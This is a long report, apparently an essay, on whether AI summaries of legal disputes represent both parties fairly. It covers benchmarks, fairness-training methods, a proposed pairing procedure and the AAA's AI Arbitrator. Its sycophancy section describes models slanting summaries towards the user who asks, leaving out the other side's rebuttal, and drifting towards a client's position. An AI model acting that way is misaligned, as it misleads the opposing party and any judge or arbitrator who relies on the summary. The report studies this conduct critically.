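The blog's summary quotes the concession. Both models' plain summaries and o1's summary for a judge omit it. Llama's plain summary and o1's summary for a judge also present the man's explanation about his passport as fact, without the words "according to him". Omitting the concession hurts him, but presenting his explanation as fact helps him, so the two effects could cancel out in a favourability score.

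These summaries condense a judge's account of a dispute, which is easier to do fairly than condensing the dispute itself. Cho and colleagues point out that a Swiss judgment records only facts that are undisputed or that a party has proved. The court has already discarded failed allegations and decided which replies succeeded. A homeowner's claim and a builder's defence would give a model far more room to choose between rival accounts. Both models tested date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer ones.

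### Whether models notice a missing rebuttal

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models can recognize faults in legal work, including summaries that leave out something essential. Its 1,414 true-or-false items are based on Korean court decisions, and three Korean attorneys checked the answers. Summarizing a decision is one of its four tasks. To create an omission, an annotator removed legally essential material from a correct summary. The 13 models tested ranged from GPT-5.4 to small open models, including several built for Korean.

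The table shows the models' average accuracy on summaries with different kinds of faults. The last column shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

| Fault | Average accuracy | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 86% | 58% |
| Opinion that only a judge should give | 77% | 60% |
| Misapplied law | 59% | 52% |
| Missing content | 60% | 58% |

The models recognized most of the invented content but did little better on omissions than a fixed answer given every time. The omission test for summaries had only 55 statements, so the average model beat the fixed answer by about one statement.

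Some of the weaker models answered yes to almost everything, and one never answered no. This lowers the average, but it doesn't explain the stronger models' results. GPT-5.4 answered yes and no about equally often, yet across all four tasks it was right on only about 58% of omission items, compared with 93% of items about invented content.

In one example, the Supreme Court of Korea held that a mortgage contract was void because the man who signed it lacked the mental capacity to understand it. The court rejected a lower court's reasoning and explained why appearing in person and signing did not prove that he understood the contract. A candidate summary gave the correct conclusion but omitted the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it, so a reader would not know that the two courts had disagreed about the evidence. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, accepted the summary.

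The model's answer is more defensible than the benchmark's scoring suggests. In the published prompts for this case, the models were told that a summary of the decision's main points follows and were asked whether it is accurate. Someone could reasonably answer yes for a summary that is correct but incomplete. Asking "Does this leave out anything a judge would need?" would test for omissions more directly. The models also had to answer in one word, so they could not list the court's points and check them off.

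*TriBench-Ko* tests whether models recognize bad summaries but doesn't test the summaries they write. A model might accept a summary that omits the rebuttal yet include the rebuttal in its own, or do the reverse. The results apply more directly to the LLM judges that developers use to compare summaries, because a judge that accepts a summary without the rebuttal can't be relied on to prefer one that includes it.

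### Structured summaries and expert rankings

A fixed structure could make a missing reply easier to notice. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) had models sort the contents of 104 Indian car insurance disputes and 351 disputes over internet domain names under the same headings, including agreed facts, points of disagreement, and each side's demands and arguments. In its example, the owner of a stolen vehicle says the theft happened on 23 December 2002, and the insurer says 18 December, the day before the policy began. The summary puts the two dates side by side under "Date of Theft", like a row in a Scott Schedule, so readers can see at once what the parties dispute.

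The structure depends on the model putting each statement under the right heading. The same example lists the insurer's version of the theft under "Facts Agreed by Both Parties". It also lists the insurer's admission that its employee failed to inspect the vehicle properly as one of the insurer's own arguments. When GPT-4o mini later rated each argument, it labelled this one "strong" because the admission could undermine the insurer's position.

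In another case, the summary credited the insurer with the vehicle owner's argument that the driver had a valid licence and that the insurer knew about it. The system correctly rated this a weak argument for the insurer, and then wrongly identified the owner as the stronger party.

Pawar and colleagues found that a single model's summary could miss important information and occasionally invent some. They therefore used three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini) and had GPT-4o mini merge their summaries, following the majority. This should remove a claim that only one model invented, but it could also remove a reply that only one model noticed.

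They had no human-written summaries for comparison, so they scored the merged summaries against sentences from the original documents that other software had sorted by type. The BERTScores were between 0.51 and 0.64, but these scores don't measure whether the summaries represented both parties fairly.

When the models used the domain-name summaries to predict the stronger party, they favoured the complainants. Mistral chose the complainant in all but two disputes. In the best setting, Llama identified the respondent as stronger in only 31% of the cases respondents had won. Pawar and colleagues call this a bias and leave its cause to future work.

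The models might have favoured complainants because of the summaries or because of their general knowledge of these disputes. Respondents formally argued their case in only 351 of the 3,681 domain-name disputes the researchers collected, and a respondent who does not reply usually loses the domain. A model that has learned how these disputes normally end would favour complainants even with a fair summary. Running the same prediction on summaries written by people would help distinguish the two explanations.

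Experts sometimes prefer a model's legal summary to a human one. In *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), second- and third-year law students ranked five summaries of each U.S. Supreme Court opinion they read, without knowing who had written them. People wrote three of the summaries: the court's official one, one from the legal database Westlaw and one from the public website Oyez. GPT-4 Turbo and a version of Mistral 7B trained on official summaries wrote the other two. The students read 33 cases and ranked the summaries on whether they included what was relevant, left out what was not, and had a clear and lawyerly style.

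GPT-4 Turbo often ranked above the human writers, including the court's own, but was no better on factual accuracy. The trained version of Mistral had higher overall automatic scores than GPT-4 Turbo, yet about a fifth of its summaries contained at least one error. In one error that could matter in a dispute, GPT-4 wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected a lower court's reasoning, when the Court had overturned the judgment on a separate constitutional ground.

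These rankings are not evidence of balance, because Heddaya and colleagues removed dissenting and concurring opinions from the texts, and the models were given only the majority's account. A good summary of a majority opinion can be as one-sided as the opinion itself, since it would include the losing party's arguments only where the majority had discussed them.

### Giving both sides equally strong arguments

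Courts that publish dissents are a better source for two-sided summaries. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used o1 to summarize 500 U.S. federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. Each summary has three paragraphs of facts, plus one paragraph of the strongest arguments for each party. They told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, change the names and not hint at who had won.

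The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which party should win. They were studying whether the models would give the same answer each time, but the results also raise a question about the summaries.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the court | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 and the court | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 and the court | 46% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 79% |
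| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 70% |

GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 79% of the time. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if they had nothing in common except a slight tendency to agree with the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may tilt each question towards one party, whereas the judges had the full record and the parties' complete arguments. They also suggest that models with similar training may reason alike.

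Both explanations could be true. To tell them apart, a researcher could have o1 write several summaries of each case. If the three models changed sides together from one summary to the next, the summaries would be influencing them. If they kept choosing the same party, their shared training or the facts of the case would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs this test, it will be unclear whether o1 followed the instruction to write with equal strength.

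Presenting both sides with equal strength is a reasonable aim for these cases because a judge had found each side persuasive. It would be a poor default where the evidence clearly favours one side, because the summary would create the false balance that *Nelson* allows a judge to avoid.

Dissents still come from judges, who have already sorted the parties' arguments. The natural next step would be to ask a model for a neutral summary of both sides' briefs, the written arguments they file, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

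The closest test on legal documents uses briefs from one side at a time. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had models condense sections of U.S. Supreme Court briefs into headings. o3-mini scored the headings from 1 to 5 by the standards of effective advocacy. GPT-4o averaged 4.3, while the lawyers' own headings averaged 3.4, partly because o3-mini rated them as unpersuasive. The test rewards a model for making one party's case sound as strong as possible, so it doesn't measure how the model would treat two opposing parties.

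*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued before the Supreme Court, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Many answers sounded plausible. But Claude was speaking as an advocate, so the experiment did not require it to be fair to the other side.

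### Asking a chatbot to settle your own quarrel

People in an argument sometimes ask a chatbot about it and then cite the answer as a neutral third party's opinion. A mediator would normally hear from both sides before giving an opinion, but a chatbot is often given only the account of one person, who wants to win the argument.

Suppose the homeowner tells the chatbot that her new roof leaks, the work finished nine weeks late and the builder will not come back, and asks for a fair summary of the dispute. She doesn't mention the skylight, the design changes or the overdue instalment. The chatbot can summarize her message faithfully and still omit the builder's entire defence, because she never provided it. Even if she pasted in his emails, she would be choosing which ones to include.

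Her wording may also influence the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) lists cues that can trigger it, including emotional claims, leading questions and first-person wording that invites validation. In response, a model can agree openly, proceed as if the user's premise were true, or leave the premise uncorrected. When summarizing, it could leave out a reply that was in the documents. The paper doesn't count every such shift as sycophancy, since a model can be sympathetic without making its answer less accurate.

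A summary can also favour the user without agreeing with anything they have said. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls this perspective sycophancy, and gives the example of a model that describes a news article from a conservative viewpoint to a conservative user. The user might not notice, because the description matches their existing view. The paper finds that context from earlier conversations often increases sycophancy. Such context may give a model many clues to a user's views.

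Cho and colleagues worry about the same thing in law firms, where a model that has spent a month helping a defence lawyer might start to write summaries that favour the defence without being told to. They call this stakeholder drift bias. They did not test it, and their role prompts are weak evidence for it because those prompts explicitly asked for helpful arguments.

The phrasing of a question can greatly affect a model's answer. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was framed for an expert. The test measured agreement, not summaries, but a person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot is more likely to write casually than like an expert.

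TriBench-Ko includes leading questions about legal documents. In one example, the question about the mortgage case begins by asking whether the lower court's decision isn't more persuasive. This should make no difference to whether a summary of the Supreme Court's decision is accurate. The benchmark reports how often models were right on average across two wordings of a question, and how often they were right on both. The share of verdicts that changed with the wording follows from these:

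share changed = 2 × (average accuracy − share right on both)

This gives 6% for GPT-5.4, 10% for GPT-5.4 mini and 19% for GPT-4o. The figures cover all four tasks and include rewordings that were not leading, so the effect of leading questions alone could be larger or smaller. GPT-5.4 was clearly steadier than GPT-4o, but none of the models had to write a summary for someone with a stake in the dispute.

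A user can also get a favourable verdict by asking more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model their 500 questions 20 times each, in identical words and with settings meant to minimize randomness. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers, which gave different weight to the same arguments, and found no unsound analysis in any of them.

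If a chatbot sided with the builder 70% of the time, and each answer was independent, a homeowner who asked three times would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one answer in her favour. She could then show the builder only that answer. The tests used hard cases that had divided judges, so verdicts in simpler disputes should vary less.

A chatbot may well be less partisan than either party, or than the friend she would otherwise have asked. It may also tell her something she doesn't want to hear, such as that the contract allows a small slope in the floor. The builder can check that himself, whoever asked. He has much less reason to accept a judgment about who was to blame for the delay if he hasn't seen what she typed.

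Sycophancy benchmarks don't yet cover summaries written for one party to a dispute well. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) lists several benchmarks, including one that tests whether models pick sides and another that measures how far they protect a user's self-image, but none of them measures which replies a model leaves out of such a summary.

A swap test could measure the effect of who is asking. The homeowner and the builder would submit the same complete set of documents and ask for the same neutral summary, but she would write "my builder" and he would write "my customer". Each would ask several times to show how much the summaries vary by chance. If his summaries mentioned the skylight much more often than hers, the difference would come from who was asking.

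## Experiments on making summaries fairer

Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention, the simplest approach, did not reduce order effects in the European Parliament study. Researchers have therefore tried choosing among several summaries, retraining the model, and giving it a plan to write from.

### Choosing the best of nine summaries

A model that summarizes the same text several times will usually include different points each time. In reranking, the model writes several candidate summaries, a second model scores them, and software keeps the one with the highest score. Ri and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write nine summaries of each set of about five short political texts. The texts in a set were either all from the left or all from the right. Qwen 2.5 14B then rated the candidates for coverage and faithfulness.

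They also used these ratings to train Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely than before training. The pairs came from Llama's own summaries, so nobody had to write examples.

Ri and colleagues compared both methods with a plain request and three other methods. In one, Llama criticized and revised its own summary. In another, three copies of the model revised their summaries after reading one another's. The third shifted the model's attention towards chosen passages. Annotators then marked the key points in the texts and the summaries. The table gives averages per summary.

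| Method | Key points kept | Key points left out | Points invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-criticism | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate between copies | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Adjusted attention | 1.21 | 3.24 | 0.71 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and DPO | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

In the human evaluation, coverage rose from 35% with a plain request to 41% with reranking and 44% with both reranking and DPO, so even the best method left out more than half of the key points. Faithfulness rose from 64% with a plain request to 67% with reranking and 72% with both.

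In the automatic evaluation, reranking with DPO raised coverage by 0.59 on a scale of 1 to 5 and faithfulness by 0.081 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ri and colleagues describe these as gains of about 12% and 8%, which are percentages of the maximum score, not of the plain request's score. The human check is more important for coverage than for faithfulness, because the same kind of coverage rating was used to choose the training examples and to test the outcome, although the two sets of ratings came from different models.

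These results show better coverage, but they don't show that balance improved, because each summary covered only one political side. If the same method raised the homeowner's coverage from 50% to 60% and the builder's from 14% to 24%, the gap between them would stay at 36 percentage points.

Reranking also can't add a reply that is missing from every candidate. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of including each of the builder's answers about the roof, the delay and the repairs, independently of the others. With nine candidates, the chance that at least one includes the answer about the roof is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%, but the chance that at least one includes all three answers is only 1 − (1 − 0.3³)⁹, or 22%. Even then, reranking by coverage might not select that candidate, because a coverage score weights all points equally. A developer could instead score candidates by the share of answered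 allegations that appear with their answers.

The choice of scorer matters too. Reranking worked worse when Ri and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with ROUGE. Huang and colleagues tried a related method on news. They had the largest model in each family pick the fairest summary from those written by all the models in that family. With Llama 3, this made the shares of left, centre and right more equal and changed little else. It hardly affected Qwen 2.5, and it made Gemma 3 worse on most of the five fairness measures. They suspect that Gemma's largest model was too small to judge well.

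They also tested four instructions meant to reduce bias. These helped on some measures but can evidently make a summary less complete, since in all three families the summaries named fewer of the people and organizations in the articles.

### Training for balance across many summaries

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models on Equal Coverage, the measure of how evenly a summary covers each side's documents. Their method, FairPO, builds its training pairs as follows:

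1. The model summarizes all the documents, and software finds which side the summary over-represents most and which it under-represents most.
2. The software removes a tenth of the documents, all from the over-represented side, and the model summarizes the rest.
3. It does the same for the under-represented side, starting again from the full set.
4. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred version and the one with the worst becomes the rejected version.

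Removing documents makes the summaries differ more in balance than three attempts at the same text would. FairPO then adds a weight to each summary in the DPO calculation, to correct slants that recur across many summaries. For a preferred summary and one side of the dispute, the weight is:

weight = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

O and U measure how much recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented a given side. C is positive if the current summary over-represents that side and negative if it under-represents it, and τ controls how strongly the weights vary. Suppose recent summaries have under-represented builders, so that O/U is 0.5, and τ is 1. A preferred summary that over-represents builders with C = 1 gets a weight of 1.33, and one that under-represents them with C = −1 gets 0.67. The software averages the weights over all sides. For rejected summaries it inverts the ratio,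 so the model learns most from the rejected summaries that add to the existing slant.

The table compares FairPO with the untrained models, an instruction to reflect the mix of opinions in the input, and ordinary DPO with pairs chosen by Equal Coverage. Lower scores are fairer. The scores are averages over product reviews and two sets of tweets, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equal Coverage: Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Coverage Parity: Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
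|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.14 | 5.12 | 5.11 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Instruction | 4.80 | 4.68 | 4.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.72 | 4.39 | 4.46 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 4.04 | 4.15 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced Coverage Parity, the measure of a consistent slant, by 62% to 73%. Equal Coverage, which measures the slant of single summaries, improved by only 12% to 21%.

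The instruction also lowered Gemma 2's factuality ratings. When another model compared summaries written with and without it, those written without it won on factuality 51 percentage points more often than they lost. FairPO caused no such drop. A similar prompt in *REFER* (2025) has the model count how many inputs take each side, then write a summary that reflects those frequencies. In a lawsuit, this would give more weight to the party that filed more documents.

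Since FairPO trains on Equal Coverage, a better Equal Coverage score is weak evidence of fairness. Li and colleagues also had people compare 30 pairs of summaries, and these raters judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. But Li and colleagues had told the raters to work out what share of the positive opinions and what share of the negative opinions each summary mentioned, and to choose the summary whose two shares were closer. The test therefore supports the software's measurements more than it supports equal coverage as a definition of fairness.

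The inputs were also short. Each contained eight reviews or 20 to 30 tweets, totalling about 320 to 680 words, and the summaries were about 50 words long. The method would need changes for a lawsuit with one claim and one defence, where removing a document would remove a party's whole case. Neither the method nor the score it trains on accounts for which statement answers which.

### Mapping events before writing

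In *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, Lei and Huang (2025) gave models a map of the events in three news articles, one each from the left, centre and right. Software finds the events in each article and labels any moral judgment attached to them, such as care, harm or betrayal. It links two mentions within an article if they refer to the same event, or if one event preceded, caused or is part of the other. It also links mentions of the same event across articles, which shows which events all three report and which only one does.

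Llama 2 and an older summarizer received this map both as tables of text and as numbers that they learned to use in training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no extra training and worked out the map themselves before writing their summaries. The training and test data came from the AllSides collection that Lee and colleagues assembled. In the table, lower scores are better for polarization (slanted content) and arousal (emotional wording), and higher scores are better for the human ratings, which are out of 100.

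| Summarizer | Polarization | Arousal | Human rating: unslanted content | Human rating: content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | 5.34 | 79 | 97 |
| GPT-4 with map | 31.8 | 3.60 | – | – |
| Trained Llama 2 | 30.3 | 2.81 | 85 | 74 |
| Trained Llama 2 with map | 27.9 | 2.46 | 90 | 87 |

The map more than halved GPT-4's polarization score, but the human evaluation did not include GPT-4 with the map. The available human ratings suggest that the automatic score exaggerates the differences. Plain GPT-4 scored 76 for polarization and trained Llama 2 scored only 30, yet people rated them within about five points of each other for unslanted content.

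Much of the improvement may also come from learning what an AllSides roundup looks like. A single example of a roundup, without any map, cut GPT-3.5's polarization from 77 to 44, and the map cut it to 32. Llama 2 trained on roundups did well even without the map. The arousal score ignores words that appear in the roundup, so summaries that resemble the roundup tend to score better. The best evidence that the map itself helps is that people found more of the articles' content and fewer invented statements in Llama 2's summaries when the model had a map.

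One of Lei and Huang's examples shows why the method could be risky for disputes. In 2017, a court refused to restore President Trump's travel ban. The right-leaning article reported Vice President Pence's promise to use "all legal means" to restore it, and the left-leaning one said Trump was challenging the constitutional checks on his power. Without the map, Llama 2 repeated the left-leaning article's accusation and omitted the court's refusal. With the map, it reported the refusal but left out both sides' arguments.

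Concentrating on shared events is reasonable for a short news item, but in the building dispute it would keep the accusation and drop the builder's answer, because both parties mention the leak and only the builder mentions the skylight. The map records causes, which could help where the parties blame different things for the same leak, but it has no link for a denial or a reply. The articles could total no more than 2,048 tokens, or about five pages.

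### Writing from an outline of both sides

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to keeping opposing points together. Its system answers questions such as whether law school is worth it, using about ten web documents that disagree. GPT-4 first picks the topics, such as cost and jobs. For each topic, it chooses the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each document. It then reads the most relevant passages of one document at a time and lists its points for "yes" and "no". The system adds these points to an outline under the topic, and GPT-4 writes a paragraph from each part.

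On the first of two datasets, with three topics per summary, the average paragraph cited 61% of the documents when the summary was based on an outline, compared with 37% for ordinary hierarchical summarization and 26% when GPT-4 read everything in one step. Balepur and colleagues also measured how far the cited documents were from an even split between yes and no. Hierarchical summarization did about as well as the outline over the whole summary, but its imbalance within single paragraphs was nearly twice as large.

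This difference matters for disputes because a summary can be balanced overall while putting the homeowner's complaints about the roof in one paragraph and the builder's complaints about money in another. A reader of the first paragraph would see no reply from the builder. The 76 participants also rated the outline method's paragraphs as more balanced, at 3.9 out of 5 on the first dataset and 3.8 on the second, compared with 2.7 and 2.8 for the one-step summaries. Hierarchical summarization came close on the first dataset, at 3.9, but scored only 3.1 on the second. Removing the yes and no labels from the outline made the summaries less balanced, even though only 80% of the labels were correct.

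However, the automatic measure counts which documents a summary cites, not which points it keeps, so one trivial sentence can count as coverage of a whole document. Two points can also be relevant to the same topic without answering each other. In one outline about electric cars, for example, the heading for affordability and the market lists the price of one model on the "yes" side and a forecast of 1% market share on the "no" side.

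### A procedure built from these parts

The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on a dispute.

1. **List each side's points**, with page numbers. The homeowner has eight and the builder has seven.
2. **Pair claims with answers.** This gives nine rows: six allegations with answers, two allegations without, and the builder's unanswered counterclaim. A person checks every row marked "no answer", because wrongly reporting that a party was silent could do more harm than leaving the row out.
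3. **Summarize each side separately**, with one attributed sentence for each point in a row.
4. **Merge by row.** The summary includes or leaves out a whole row, never half of one.
5. **Swap the order and compare.** The model repeats the procedure with the builder's documents first, and a person checks any row or answer that appears in only one version.

For the building dispute, the result might read:

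> The homeowner says the new roof leaks. The builder says the water comes through a skylight her own roofer fitted. She says the work finished nine weeks late, and he says she changed the design twice. She says he did not come back to repair defects, and he says he offered to do so once she paid an overdue instalment. He is claiming that £9,000 instalment, and the record contains no reply from her. They also dispute the floor, the wiring and the price of the bricks. He has not answered her complaints about the garden wall and rubble in the drive.

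This takes 98 words, which leaves 102 for the parties, the contract and the dates. It spells out three answered allegations and includes the answer to each. The parties could also confirm the table before anyone relies on the summary.

Some evidence supports listing the points before writing a summary. Balepur and colleagues found that an outline with labelled points produced more balanced summaries than free-form notes. *Gavel* (2026), which evaluates summaries of long legal cases, uses a 26-item checklist that includes what each party asks the court for, so it would cover the builder's counterclaim. But Pawar and colleagues' system sometimes attributed one party's argument to the other, so the list also needs checking.

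Pairing has the weakest evidence, though every later step depends on it. *Overview of the CAIL 2023 Argument Mining Track* (2024) describes a competition on Chinese judgments. Entrants first had to pick which of five defence arguments answered the plaintiff's, and later had to find every such pair in a whole judgment. The second task is harder because only a few of the possible pairs are real. The best model in the work on argument networks by Cunningham and colleagues was 74% accurate. At that rate, a model that matched each of the builder's six answers independently would get all six right only 16% of the time. In the same tests, adding examples to the prompt barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and cut the accuracy of Qwen3 30B from 64% to 45%. An English defence should be easier to pair, since it has to respond to each allegation.

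The best evidence for separate summaries is that two-level hierarchical summarization reduced order effects in European Parliament debates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research in which hierarchical methods improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text tested. They suggest the divisions must follow the structure of the material, which is a reason to divide a dispute by row. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for writing news, similarly produces an "agree" and a "disagree" summary before merging them. Its merging instructions include removing emotionally charged phrases, which would be a mistake if the dispute is about one of those phrases.

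Merging by row keeps each accusation with its answer if the pairs are correct, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right rows.

Swapping the order of the source documents can reveal order bias but does not fix it. Ma cites earlier work in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect favoured the group that came first. Court files usually group documents by party, so their summaries could favour the first party. A person rather than an LLM should compare the two versions row by row, because the LLM judges that Zarei and colleagues tested often changed their verdicts when the order of two summaries changed.

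The studies of reranking, FairPO, event maps and outlines all used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may gain less from these methods. Scott Schedules would be a good first test for the whole procedure, because the parties have already matched each complaint with its response. A researcher could scatter the entries across two long filings, have a current model summarize the filings once with the procedure and once with a plain request, and count how many complaints appear in each summary without their responses.

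## AI summaries in use by courts, arbitrators and news services

Checking whether a summary is fair to both sides requires both the record and the summary. In arbitration, both are usually confidential. Many court filings are public, but a summary written for a judge normally stays in the judge's office. News summaries are easier to check because anyone can read the articles and ask a chatbot about them. So far, courts and arbitration bodies have published a lot about procedure but very little about how well their summaries represent each side.

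### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and has since added commercial disputes. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator signs every award.

The deadlines and fees below come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The description of the software comes mostly from the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

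1. The claimant files a brief overview of the dispute and the amount claimed, and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the process and respond. A counterclaim costs another $2,500.
2. The parties take turns to file their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round.
3. The system summarizes each party's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the result.
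4. The system writes summaries of the case, the claims, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline. The parties can comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
5. The system summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

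The parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. The arbitrator must issue the final award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and afterwards can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The comment stage is therefore the parties' last chance within the arbitration to point out a missing argument.

Even if both parties approve the case summary, the later analysis can neglect one side's point. Suppose the summary includes both the leaking roof and the skylight, and the homeowner and the builder both approve it. The analysis could still discuss the leak at length and give the skylight half a sentence. The builder would find out only when he read the award, if it mentioned the skylight. Until then, only the arbitrator could notice the problem, by checking the analysis against the approved summary or the original submissions.

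The association says on its website that the tool does not make case decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. The two statements are compatible because the human has the final word, but the rules show more clearly how much the software has done before the human arbitrator begins.

The procedure also affects balance before the software writes anything, because the system and the arbitrator consider only what the parties submit. The American Arbitration Association announced in a January update, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), that a party with a counterclaim could now file a reply in support of it. A builder counterclaiming £9,000 could use that reply to respond to a homeowner who said she had already paid.

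### What party review can and cannot correct

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), an official of the association said that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments. Parties can review the summaries to check that the system got their evidence and arguments right.

Review by the parties should work well for catching missing and misstated points. If the system produced the 200-word summary of the building dispute, the builder would see at once that his counterclaim and the skylight were missing. He knows his case better than checking software does, and he has money at stake. He can also match accusations with answers himself, which current models do unreliably.

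The builder can correct only what he is shown. The rules let parties comment on summaries of "their claims, evidence, exhibits, and legal authority". If that meant only his own material, he could confirm that the summary mentioned the skylight, but not that it did so beside the accusation. In practice, parties seem to see more than that, since the law firm Dechert describes a single case summary that both parties review for accuracy.

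Emphasis is harder to correct than factual errors. In *Hewson*, neither lawyer objected to the slanted summing-up. Similarly, a party asked whether an AI summary is accurate may find no error in any sentence, even if the summary's emphasis hurts their case.

The parties may also differ in how well they can check a draft summary. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. Suppose a draft omits four points from each side. The homeowner's lawyer notices three of her missing points, while the builder, who has no lawyer, notices one of his. If the arbitrator accepts every correction, the summary still lacks one of the homeowner's points and three of the builder's. It now favors the homeowner, though both parties appear to have approved it.

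The arbitrator could still catch this by reading the submissions. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, a commentary published by Georgetown Law, warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of the system's output. People who check a machine's recommendations tend to accept even those with errors, which psychologists call automation bias. Gorer offers no evidence that this has happened with the AI Arbitrator, but an arbitrator with only a few days to finish an award has a practical reason to rely on the draft.

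The association also offers the Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding decision from only one party's submission. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* presents it as a planning aid and warns against confusing it with the arbitration process. The warning is sensible because the simulator has the same weakness as a chatbot given only one side's account.

### The association's figures and the outside evidence

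The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Its website describes similar figures as "early results" from its AI Arbitrator. But the association had already published such figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), where it attributed them to "early testing". According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. The figures published before the launch therefore can't describe completed cases.

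Other figures from the association do not match these. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's statement that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That is a saving of 50% using the low figures and 40% using the high ones, both about twice the advertised saving. Parties who used all the time the rules allow would also spend 40 business days, or eight weeks, on filings before the comment stage began, even without a counterclaim. The 30–45 day estimate is therefore possible only if parties file early or the clock starts later.

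These figures concern speed and cost. On accuracy, AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI*, a February 2026 presentation, states that the association evaluated the system against completed cases before launch and monitors it through the edits people make. Its benchmark is "human parity", meaning performance as good as a person's, but the presentation gives no results and doesn't specify which tasks were compared. A draft award could match the outcome a human arbitrator reached even if the summary behind it left out half of the losing party's answers.

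Neither the number of completed cases nor the rate at which parties correct summaries appears to be public. The association could probably publish totals without breaching confidentiality, including how many missing points the parties reported and how many corrections came from people without lawyers. Even then, a low correction rate could mean either that the summaries were good or that few parties read them closely. To tell which, someone independent would have to compare a sample of summaries with the submissions.

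The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. Experience may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, and the survey doesn't show that the trust is deserved in either case.

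The best-known court ruling on AI in arbitration so far concerns fabricated sources rather than unfair summaries. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Québec set aside an award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a case that did not involve the AAA's system. The arbitrator had cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. The losing side argued that he had delegated part of his decision to AI. No state court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before this one, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

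It is much harder to prove that a summary is unbalanced than to prove that a cited case doesn't exist, which anyone can check by looking it up. If an arbitrator relied on a summary that omitted the builder's argument about the skylight, the builder's only evidence would be an award that didn't discuss it. That would prove little, because arbitrators often leave out arguments they considered and rejected.

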